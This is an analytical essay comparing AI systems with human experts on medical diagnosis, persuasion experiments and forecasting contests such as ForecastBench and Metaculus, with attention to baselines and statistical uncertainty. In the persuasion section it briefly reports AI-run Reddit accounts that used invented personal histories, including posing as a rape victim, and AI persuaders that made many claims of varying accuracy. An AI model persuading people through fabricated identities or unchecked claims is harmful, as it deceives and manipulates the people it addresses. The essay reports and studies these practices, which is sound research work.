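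### Published cases and real patients

The journal selects cases that are difficult and instructive, which usually means they puzzled good doctors. This selection probably exaggerates the AI's lead, just as the filter on Humanity's Last Exam worked against the models. Consistent with this, MAI-DxO led the doctors by 47 points on the journal cases but by 34 on the emergency ones.

Neither set shows how a system would perform with ordinary patients. Nobody in the journal cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint, and the emergency set contains only people who were later admitted to hospital. A system that suspects a rare disease in everyone with a headache would do well on many journal cases but cause a great deal of harm in a clinic. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives.

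Published cases may also have been in the models' training data, a problem known as contamination. Nori and colleagues hid the 56 newest cases from their developers, and most of these were published after the tested models' training data ended. The AI systems did at least as well on the new cases as on the old ones, which is good evidence that memorization did not explain the 2025 results. This evidence is weaker for GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026 and could have been trained on all 304 cases. But if GPT-5.5 had memorized the answers, it should have scored higher than 72% when working alone.

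The most serious gap between the test and medical practice is that nobody examined a patient. The cases were text, and neither the AI nor the doctors could perform a physical examination or look at a scan, according to Elbalad News. A clinician had already found and recorded signs such as rashes and murmurs. In NDTV's *Microsoft AI Beats Doctors In Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases*, Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, criticises multiple-choice tests because no patient ever came to him "with a nice summary". But every case in his own study began with a summary, whose writer had already decided which findings were worth mentioning, such as the red cells of the man in Argentina.

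Microsoft plans to address some of this with a study at Beth Israel. Patients will receive their usual care, including triage, specialist consultations and tests, and those who consent will also use MAI-DxO. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* says that the researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. King expects the study to start within months but has given no date. The study should show how the system compares with a hospital's normal mix of generalists and specialists. But if the recommendations don't affect treatment, it cannot show whether patients would be better off.

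In October 2026, Google published a study, also with Beth Israel, in which its diagnostic system AMIE took part in real urgent-care visits while doctors watched live.

### The Harvard emergency study

A study led by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel, published in *Science* in April 2026, used real emergency records and a more demanding human baseline. It compared a preview version of o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, with two attending physicians (senior doctors who have finished their training) who reviewed the same records. According to the magazine *Reason*, two other attendings graded the diagnoses without knowing their source.

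ChatAI's *AI Diagnoses Patients More Accurately Than Doctors in Emergency Room Study* (2026) reports a sample of 76 emergency patients. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the researchers asked for diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. They did not clean up the records first. The model's lead was clearest at triage, when the least information was available.

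| At triage | Exact or very close diagnosis | Records out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 67.1% | 51 |
| First attending | 55.3% | 42 |
| Second attending | 50.0% | 38 |

The model's lead over the better doctor is nine records. If the two sets of results were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 4 percentage points in the doctor's favour to 27 in the model's. The interval is probably narrower because the model and the doctor worked from the same records, but with so few patients the lead could still be partly luck. Two doctors are also too few to represent attendings in general, let alone the best of them.

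The gaps were much larger in other parts of the study. On published case studies, o1-preview included the right diagnosis in its list of possibilities 78% of the time, compared with about 30% for doctors. The standard was lower than in the Microsoft study, where GPT-5 scored 78.9%, because o1-preview could list several diagnoses and Microsoft accepted only one. On five short cases about what to do next for a patient, the model scored 89% and doctors 34%.

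The model's lead fell from about 50 points on published and prepared cases to 12 points over the better doctor on real records. The tasks and doctors also differed, so the type of case may not fully explain the drop. But the Microsoft study shows the same pattern, and the smaller figure is the better guide for a hospital estimating how much a model would improve diagnosis of its own arriving patients.

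The researchers were surprised by how well the model did on the emergency records, but they stressed that the results do not mean AI can practise medicine on its own. In Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026), they point out that a model might name the right disease and still make unnecessary recommendations. A test that scores only the diagnosis would miss those recommendations. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), from the medical reference service epocrates, takes a similar view and recommends using such models for second opinions until studies have followed real patients.

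### The American Medical Association dispute

In a 2026 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla reviewed hundreds of studies. They concluded that for the "cognitive" parts of medicine, AI alone will probably provide better care than either doctors alone or doctors working with AI. They believe AI already surpasses doctors at five basic tasks, including getting relevant information from patients, making diagnoses and managing chronic diseases. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves.

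John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, disputed the paper even though it appeared in the association's own journal. According to Landymore (2026), in *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper Finding AI Is Now Outperforming*, Whyte objected that some of the studies were simulations instead of blinded experiments and that some contradicted the paper's conclusion. His example was a *Nature* article from February, which found that most patients struggled to get the expertise they needed from AI chatbots. Whyte sees potential in the technology as part of a care plan that a doctor oversees.

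The objection about simulations is strong, and it applies to the Microsoft study. The Harvard graders were blinded, but they graded diagnoses on paper, and blinding cannot show how a patient would have fared. The *Nature* result is direct evidence against the claim that AI is better at getting information from patients. A model may be able to match a set of symptoms to a disease and still fail because the patient never mentions one of the symptoms.

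Khosla invests in technology companies and the association represents doctors, so both have an interest in the debate. Their main disagreement is over whether a doctor who supervises an AI system improves or worsens its decisions, and comparing doctors with machines provides no evidence on that.

### Doctors working with AI

To settle that question, a trial needs a third group, in which doctors use the AI. The study of medical evidence that Kulveit and colleagues cite had one and found that people and AI together were more accurate than either alone. This is evidence against Emanuel and Khosla's conclusion, though appraising written evidence is a different task from treating a patient.

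Some algebra shows why the result can go either way. Suppose that an AI system is right in a share a of cases. A doctor sees each of its answers, wrongly overrules a share f of the correct ones, and fixes a share g of the wrong ones. The accuracy of the doctor and the AI together is then

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g

This is higher than a only if

g / f > a / (1 − a)

MAI-DxO was right on 80.3% of the emergency cases. For a doctor reviewing its answers to improve on that score, the share of wrong answers they fix would have to be more than about four times the share of right answers they spoil. A doctor who fixed 30% of the wrong answers and overruled 10% of the right ones would bring the pair's score to about 78%, far better than the 46.8% that doctors scored alone, but slightly worse than the AI alone.

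If the AI were right 90% of the time, the required ratio would rise to 9. This supports Emanuel and Khosla's point that supervision becomes harder to justify as AI improves. But the ratio a doctor actually achieves depends on what the doctor knows. A doctor who has examined the patient may spot errors that nobody could find from the written record, so g could be high even for a very accurate system. Some errors are also much worse than others, so a doctor who catches the few fatal ones may be worth having even if overall accuracy falls slightly.

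A contest between doctor and machine measures a and the doctor's own accuracy, but not f or g. A third arm measures the combined effect of f and g, and researchers can find each rate if they record the AI's answer and the doctor's final decision in every case. The Beth Israel study could do this if some doctors see MAI-DxO's recommendations before deciding. Otherwise it will be another contest between doctor and machine, though with real patients.

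### Specialists who read images

Radiology already has trials in which one arm uses AI assistance, and the humans in them are specialists. A Swedish study published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 suggests that mammography with AI assistance may be better at detecting breast cancer. People who read mammograms do so for a living, so this is a much higher baseline than a generalist with an unfamiliar case. The finding supports giving such specialists the tool, but it does not show that the tool alone would outperform them.

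In a Mayo Clinic study, a model detected pancreatic cancer an average of 475 days earlier than clinicians had, using abdominal CT scans from people later diagnosed with the disease. This points to a possible advantage over current practice, but doctors may have ordered the scans for other reasons, so specialists looking specifically for early cancer might also have caught some of the cases sooner.

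The 475 days also don't measure false alarms, which matter a great deal for a rare disease. In a hypothetical example, if one in 1,000 people scanned will develop the cancer, and the model flags every such person along with 5% of everyone else, it would raise about 51 alarms per 1,000 scans, 50 of them false. A fair comparison would test the model and radiologists on the same mix of healthy and sick people and count both missed cancers and false alarms.

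## Persuasion: AI systems against champion debaters and canvassers

Persuasiveness depends on the listener, so researchers can measure it by asking people for their views before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used this method in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The team, from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, registered its plans for each experiment before collecting the data. It also made an unusual effort to recruit strong human persuaders and help them do well, but the AI systems were still more persuasive.

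### How the experiments measured persuasion

The first three experiments used ten British policy proposals, each stated with a drawback, such as that the UK should keep the monarchy even if it costs taxpayers and leaves an unelected head of state. Participants rated their view of a proposal on three 0–100 scales, discussed it in a text chat with a person or an AI system arguing for it, and then answered the same questions again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A typical chat lasted seven turns and 14 minutes, and participants could leave after the second turn. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

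In simplified form, the effect of a type of persuader is the number c in

view after = b × (view before) + c + adjustments

where c is zero for the control group. The adjustments allow for the issue, the participant's earlier chats, and differences between individual persuaders and participants. An effect of 5 points means that people with the same starting view ended up 5 points more in favour of the proposal than they would have after a neutral chat. Because the model allows for differences between persuaders, its confidence intervals, unlike those in *TasteVal*, reflect some of the luck in who took part.

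In the first two experiments, participants were more likely to drop out of chats with human persuaders than with the AI. If the people who left were the easiest to persuade, the results would have overstated the AI's lead. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the results under worst-case assumptions about the missing people, and the AI's lead shrank but did not disappear.

### Finding and preparing the elite

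Persuaders have no rating list like the ones for chess players. The researchers therefore recruited people with different claims to expertise:

- winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament that the researchers held for members of the public
- debaters who had competed at world championship level
- 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations each.

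None of these groups matches the task perfectly. Competitive debaters usually try to convince trained judges rather than the person they are arguing with. Canvassers try to persuade members of the public, but normally in person. The tournament winners had shown they were good at online persuasion, but they came from a pool of ordinary survey participants.

Picking winners by tournament is also harder than it sounds, because much of the result of any one conversation depends on the other person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that persuaders' true average effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, while the results of a single persuader's conversations have a standard deviation of 20. After n conversations each, the share of the variation in persuaders' average scores that reflects real skill is

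3² / (3² + 20²/n)

If someone scores above average over ten conversations, only 18% of that lead is expected to persist in future conversations, compared with 69% after a hundred. A 6-point lead would be expected to shrink to about 1 point in the first case and about 4 points in the second. A short tournament can therefore let in many people who were mainly lucky. Their luck does not inflate the human baseline, however, because the winners faced the AI in new conversations with new participants.

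The experts had good conditions. They could choose their issues, research them in advance and practise for hours in live, structured sessions, and they could earn cash bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers received the issues seven days ahead and earned £140 an hour, with a chance to win prizes.

The debaters later returned for a second experiment, in which a coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own records, and see what the AI would have said at key moments. This resembles Shin Jin-seo's preparation against KataGo. Few studies of AI and human experts have given the experts a similar chance to prepare.

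The researchers tested six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the policy chats, they told the models to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. Developers have released stronger models since, so the results may understate the current gap.

### The size of the lead

According to the summary in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), the AI systems moved people's views about 5 points further than the elite debaters and canvassers did. Coaching did not remove the AI's advantage over the debaters.

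In the third experiment, the canvassers moved views by 6.9 points relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.5). The AI moved views 5.9 points further (4.3 to 7.5), for a total of about 12.8, so the canvassers had a bit more than half the AI's effect.

These are group averages, and 19 people from one firm are unlikely to include the most persuasive person in the country. Hackenburg and colleagues fairly describe the AI systems' opponents as "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit", which is a narrower claim than calling them the best humans.

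Older results were much closer. In *This House Debates AI*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five raters judged each debate, and the model won 51.2% of the time and ranked 6th out of 21 on average score. The raters judged the quality of the debate rather than reporting changes in their own views, so the gap between this near tie and the later results can't be attributed entirely to better models. But a 2025 review that Tadepalli cites also found rough parity across seven studies, with large differences depending on the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

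### Slowing the AI down

To find out why the AI was ahead, Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the pace of the elite debaters, who had averaged 51 words per message and taken 92 seconds to reply. Adding a delay was simple, but the models did not reliably keep to a word limit. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day, using

new target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the conversations already collected. If a model has averaged 60 words by the halfway point, its new target is (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words, which would bring its final average to 51.

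Coached debaters could tie with this slower AI. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed. Participants' ratings of its argument strength and of their own learning each fell by about 11.8 points. Their ratings of feeling understood and of enjoying the chat fell by a little over half as much. They also rated the slower AI 7.5 points more human-like, which suggests that hiding the persuader's identity had not worked perfectly at full speed.

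The number of claims was also closely related to how persuasive people were. Across the groups and versions of the AI, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, people were only 0.9 points less persuasive than full-speed AI, with an interval from 3.0 points less persuasive to 1.1 points more.

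In an earlier experiment with more than 42,000 people in the UK, models that put more facts into their answers were also more persuasive, while tailoring the answers to a person's views and background made little difference, according to *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026). This makes personalisation a less likely explanation, although an older study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found that a model with access to personal data had an advantage. That model debated ordinary participants and was more persuasive than its opponent in 64.4% of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive.

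These results do not prove that facts alone explain the persuasion. The speed limit changed the delay, the length and the number of facts at once. Interested participants may also stay longer and so hear more claims, which would explain part of the relationship. And because the slower AI tied with debaters who had been coached, coaching may have closed part of the gap.

### Whether speed should count

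A debater who replies with 51 words after 92 seconds produces about 33 words a minute, including the time spent reading and thinking. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, and champion debaters often go faster. The text chat therefore held the debaters well below their normal pace without slowing the AI. This is a serious flaw in a test of whether AI systems understand persuasion better than champions do, and slowing the AI is a reasonable way to correct it. A campaign choosing who should answer messages on its website would care about the full-speed result instead.

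The 51-word limit may have removed an advantage in knowledge as well as an unfair advantage in typing speed. Making five relevant claims in a message requires knowing five relevant things, and 51 words leave little room to use that knowledge, however quickly it was collected. The AI could therefore have tied with the debaters while knowing far more about each issue. An exchange of letters, with several days and unlimited words for both sides, would better separate knowledge from typing speed, because speed could not explain a win by the AI.

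The models' accuracy varied widely, with some more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less so. A participant who reads 37 claims in 15 minutes can't check many of them, so a persuader could gain from making more claims even when many are wrong. Making unsupported claims quickly is arguably a persuasive ability, but it isn't what people usually mean by being good at argument.

### Asking for money

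In the final experiment, the AI and the canvassers tried to raise money for the charity Save the Children. Participants had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it after a chat that typically lasted ten minutes. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, whose team had collected £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to give concrete facts about what each donation achieves.

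The figures below are from the June 2026 version of the paper. One point on the donation scale is one penny per participant.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Canvassers against control, policy views | 6.9 points | 5.4 to 8.5 |
| AI against canvassers, policy views | 5.9 points | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Canvassers against control, donations | 6.4p | 0.0 to 12.8 |
| AI against control, donations | 17.2p | 11.3 to 23.1 |
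| AI against canvassers, donations | 10.8p | 6.4 to 15.1 |

By these figures, the AI was 2.7 times as effective as the canvassers. The June version gives the ratio as "nearly 3x", and the November revision gives it as more than three times. Both ratios are much less certain than they sound, because they divide by the canvassers' effect, which could have been close to zero or about twice the estimate. The difference of 10.8 pence is a more reliable measure.

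The ratio also compares only the donations beyond what people gave after a neutral chat. If people would have given 40 pence anyway (an invented figure), the AI's total would be about 57 pence and the canvassers' about 46, so the AI would have raised only 23% more.

Participants rated the AI higher on all 14 questions about how it had persuaded them, including questions about strategies the researchers had not asked it to use. Hackenburg and colleagues see this as a sign of broad skill. But people who liked the conversation may have given high marks for everything, so these ratings are weak evidence about why the AI raised more.

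Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the paper overstates this result because we may not learn much about real giving from donations of a fraction of a pound. AppcoUK's past donors gave an average of about £36.50 each, from their own money rather than a bonus a researcher had just given them. The experiment does show that the AI's advantage extends beyond questionnaire answers, but persuading someone to give 11 more pence is far from persuading them to set up a monthly payment.

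### Influence outside the experiment

The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour to stay and talk. Simon argues that in ordinary life, getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion would cost a political campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful, but much smaller than one would expect given that generating text costs almost nothing.

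A field experiment from November 2026 shows that AI persuasion depends heavily on the setting. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this chatbot had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

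Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. The strong effect of the single conversation independently supports the finding that AI can persuade people who are willing to talk. The stealthy chatbot's effect may have been weak partly because its users seldom brought up economic policy. The experiment had no human persuader, so it does not contradict the finding that AI beats canvassers in conversation.

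Neither canvassers nor chatbots can force anyone to talk, but canvassers can knock on a door or stop someone in the street. With effects of 6.9 points per conversation for canvassers and 12.8 for chatbots, a canvassing team would need nearly twice as many conversations to have the same total influence. But one AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once, so which has more influence depends on how many people agree to talk.

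Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in the studies, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it with visible effects, yet there is no evidence of this. That is a reason for doubt, though the lack of evidence could also be due to weak adoption or the difficulty of spotting successful covert persuasion. In one live test that favoured the AI, accounts that researchers from Zurich ran with GPT-4o on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView did about as well as the top 2% of human users, according to Linch. The accounts used invented personal histories, including one of a rape victim, so deception may explain some of their success. People also go to that forum to have their views challenged, so getting their attention was not a problem.

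All the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were in writing and between strangers. Other research they cite suggests that talking by video would not change much, since video was only slightly more persuasive than text and attentive listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. But a canvasser at the door or a long-trusted friend may have advantages that neither text nor video captures.

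The main results also describe people's views immediately after the chat. Linch mentions a 2024 study in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. That study had no human persuaders, and field experiments have found lasting effects from canvassing too. An AI lead of 5 or 6 points could therefore grow or shrink over time, depending on whether people forget a long list of facts faster than a conversation with a person.

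Linch places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional, after weighing the experiments against the lack of visible real-world effects. This estimate covers a much broader skill than changing someone's mind in a chat, including building relationships, holding the public's attention and inventing ideologies. It is therefore compatible with the experiments, which are good evidence that AI systems beat most professionals at persuading willing strangers in short written conversations. A top diplomat or politician may spend years earning the trust of a few people, and no experiment has yet given an AI system that task.

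## Forecasting: AI systems against superforecasters

Questions about future events avoid the contamination that affects exam questions, because nobody has the answers yet. For example, neither a model nor a human can look up whether a swimmer will still hold a world record next month.

Testing on past events is quicker than waiting for future ones, but less reliable. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes flaws in early studies that reported near-expert forecasting by language models. Some studies asked about events that the models could have read about in training. In others, the models' web searches turned up articles written after the outcome was known. ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with expert forecasters, uses future events instead. Its organisers wait 50 days before adding a new system to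 the leaderboard, and some of their questions run for ten years.

Another drawback is that scores are noisy. A 70% forecast may be exactly right even if the event doesn't happen, so it takes many questions to tell good forecasters from lucky ones.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score,

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. On an event that happens, a 90% forecast scores 0.01 and a 70% forecast scores 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, they score 0.81 and 0.49. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

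If the true chance of the event is p, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The second term is zero only when f equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. The first term is due to luck, which skill cannot remove.

Suppose that every event on a test has a true chance of 80%, and that one forecaster always says 80% and another always says 70%. The first forecaster's score is better by only 0.01 on average, but the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.08. A lead of 0.01 would therefore need about 250 independent questions to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

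### One superforecaster or many

Superforecasters are people who have consistently done well in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

"Superforecaster-level" usually refers to the pooled forecast of a group, which tends to be more accurate than a typical member's. A model can therefore be more accurate than most superforecasters but less accurate than their median forecast. A reader raised this objection to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* and suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people. The objection has since weakened, because the leading AI entry on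 ForecastBench now combines forecasts from several models.

### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) drew questions from nine sources. Four are forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events: Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. These supply "market questions", such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other five, including Wikipedia and Yahoo Finance, provide regularly updated data. A program turns this data into "dataset questions", such as whether the number of riots in the Philippines will rise.

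Thirty-nine superforecasters worked on 200 questions over nine days in July 2024. Each first forecast 20 random questions alone. About halfway through the nine days, they could see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. Each question received at least three forecasts and eight on average, and the median became the human baseline. Karger and colleagues also surveyed 500 members of the public.

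The superforecasters scored 0.096, the public's median score was 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. The best model without access to the market's forecasts scored 0.136.

The superforecasters have not taken part since, so newer models answer different questions, which may be easier or harder. The organisers therefore adjust each score for difficulty. On market questions, they subtract the market's Brier score. If the market gave an event a 90% chance and it didn't happen, the market scored 0.81. A forecaster who said 80% scored 0.64, which is bad in absolute terms but 0.17 better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from how forecasters did on them. A constant then puts the adjusted scores back on a familiar scale.

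The table shows how the gap has changed. Only the first row uses unadjusted scores. The last two rows cover only market questions, and their scores are converted from the Brier Index, a percentage scale that ForecastBench has used since March 2026.

| Results | Superforecasters | Leading AI system |
|---|---|---|
| First results, 2024 | 0.096 | 0.122 |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 |
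| April 2026, market questions | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| August 2026, market questions | 0.060 | 0.055 |

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives the October figures, and *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) gives the March figures.

The superforecasters' score on market questions became much worse between April and August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The pool of questions had become harder, which changed the constant in the scores. This change affects superforecasters and AI systems equally, so the difference between their scores is more informative than either score alone. The leading AI system went from 0.020 behind the superforecasters to 0.005 ahead.

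In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. For the top system, built by the startup Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur about 41% of the time if both sides were equally accurate. This does not prove equal accuracy, because a small human sample can hide a real difference. The institute warned that its comparison becomes less reliable as the superforecasters' 2024 forecasts age, and announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

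### What the market price is worth

In the leaderboard's main comparison, AI systems receive a market forecast that is about ten days old, and a system can do well by copying it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, measured how much the price helps. ForecastBench runs its own basic models with and without the price.

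| Forecaster, market questions | Brier Index (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50.0 |
| Basic models without the price | 51.5 |
| Basic models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price they were given | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The basic models' forecasts on these questions were almost useless without the market price, and even with it they were less accurate than the price itself. The models had no search tools, so a system that can read the news should do better.

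The superforecasters also saw the market prices (at least one mentioned them in a written explanation), so the comparison is fair to them in this respect. But it mainly measures how much each side can improve on a market's forecast, and a system that does this well may be much less useful on a question nobody is betting on.

Few AI systems have significantly beaten the market or similar baselines. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market and found that 442 were significantly worse. None was significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were significantly better. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, a 2026 paper that used 400 past ForecastBench questions, similarly reports that only its own method significantly beat a simple baseline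 built from crowd estimates and historical rates.

Dominus argues that the uncorrected results are fair for the superforecasters and Cassi because other people had already singled them out. This argument holds for the superforecasters, who were the only expert panel. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled it out after it topped the leaderboard, and the best of hundreds of entries is likely to have been lucky. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* likewise said that, with enough evaluations, some system will eventually pass the human score by chance.

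The evidence on the superforecasters is also limited. Only 57 of their market questions had been resolved by August 2026, yet these count for half of their overall score. Their lead over the market was 0.017 (95% confidence interval about 0.002 to 0.035), while Cassi's was 0.022 (about 0.006 to 0.040). These intervals overlap too much to tell which is better.

### Objections from the superforecasters' side

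Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, disputed the parity claim in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the 2024 panel worked largely alone and rarely updated its forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and update theirs as news arrives. "Largely alone" is a little strong, since half of the exercise allowed discussion. But the panel made its forecasts within nine days, and a client would expect updates for as long as a question stayed open.

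The company also argues that many of the questions are a poor test of judgment. For example, whether July will be the warmest on record counts as a market question, but it can largely be answered from climate data. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* also points out that AI developers have had two years to study the dataset questions, while the superforecasters saw them for the first time in 2024.

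Good Judgment's own counterexample is weaker. In September 2025, its superforecasters gave a 100% chance that the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates. The market probability was in the low 90s, and an AI system that the Financial Times was testing had dipped below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but going from 92% to 100% improved the Brier score by only 0.0064, and would have worsened it by 0.15 if the Fed had not cut. One such success is little evidence of who forecasts better.

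People may still be better at some types of question. In 2024, Karger and colleagues asked models for the chances of different combinations of two events, such as both happening or only one. The best model scored 0.130 and the superforecasters 0.076 (lower is better), even though the superforecasters' figure came from multiplying their separate forecasts as if the events were unrelated. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still think AI is worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. A new test of this is under way.

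### Bots against professional forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same new questions. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* covers January to April 2026. Ten professionals answered 99 questions on subjects from elections to oil prices. They competed against the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions, so any luck that helped a bot get selected did not count towards its score in the contest. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

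Metaculus compares each team's pooled forecast using a logarithmic score. For an event that happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
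| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the shortfall was about 1%, too small to distinguish from zero. The professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to have larger margins on the questions where they scored better.

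Individually, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot. But they could see one another's forecasts and discuss the questions, so their individual scores already included some of the benefit of pooling. They also had three days per question, while each bot had an hour and a half. The team result is more useful for an employer choosing between a bot and a group of professionals. Neither result shows how one professional working alone would compare with one bot.

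### The Metaculus Cup

An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. Other AIs finished second and fifth, and humans finished third and fourth. Hindustan Times reports that there were hundreds of entrants but does not give the winning margin.

Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot and estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat entries from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This could mean that the underlying models matter more than the software around them, or that luck strongly affects the final ranking.

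The scoring may also have helped the bots. Entrants earned the most points by being closest to the answer for longest, which rewards anyone who can follow every question and update their forecasts immediately. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes how Preseen's bot read Amharic election results in PDFs and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. Few people would do that much research for a share of $5,000. The writer calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

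The Cup's entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Because the Cup lasts about four months, it cannot show who is better at forecasting years ahead. One forecaster at the startup Mantic believes people are still better at this.

Betting profits are further evidence, since a bot can make money consistently only if its forecasts are better than the market's. FutureSearch, whose bot came fifth, had gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio since June. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. However, that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and people hear about such results because they are exceptional.

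### Fantasy football

Fantasy football is a forecasting contest in which players pick a team of real footballers and score points for what those footballers do in matches. The English Premier League's official game had more than 13 million teams in the 2025–26 season, so its top 1,000 are roughly the best one in 13,000.

In November 2026, Reuters analysed seven teams that a sports marketing firm ran on instructions from AI chatbots. Over the first eight weeks of the season, the teams averaged 499 points, about the same as the average human player's 502. They were far behind the top 1,000 players, who averaged about 75 points more.

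Reuters found that the chatbots made about as few transfers as the top fantasy football players but chose worse captains, whose points count double. They also left more points on the bench than a typical fantasy player. Experts told Reuters that models struggle most to predict whether a footballer will play at all, because that depends on injuries and managers' decisions.

Eight weeks is a short time to separate skill from luck. If luck alone gave players' eight-week totals a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure), the top 1,000 of 13 million equally skilled players would average about 80 points above everyone else, slightly more than the lead Reuters found. Reuters doesn't say how it chose its top 1,000. Much of their lead could be luck if it took them from this season's table, but the lead is much better evidence of skill if it chose them for their results in earlier seasons.

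The chatbots' own average is uncertain too. With the same invented figure, the margin of error for seven independent teams would be about 15 points either way, and up to 39 if the chatbots all chose nearly the same footballers. A 3-point difference from the average human is therefore too small to show whether the chatbots are somewhat better or worse than average. A full 38-week season would make a steady difference in skill about twice as clear, because the difference adds up each week while luck partly cancels out.

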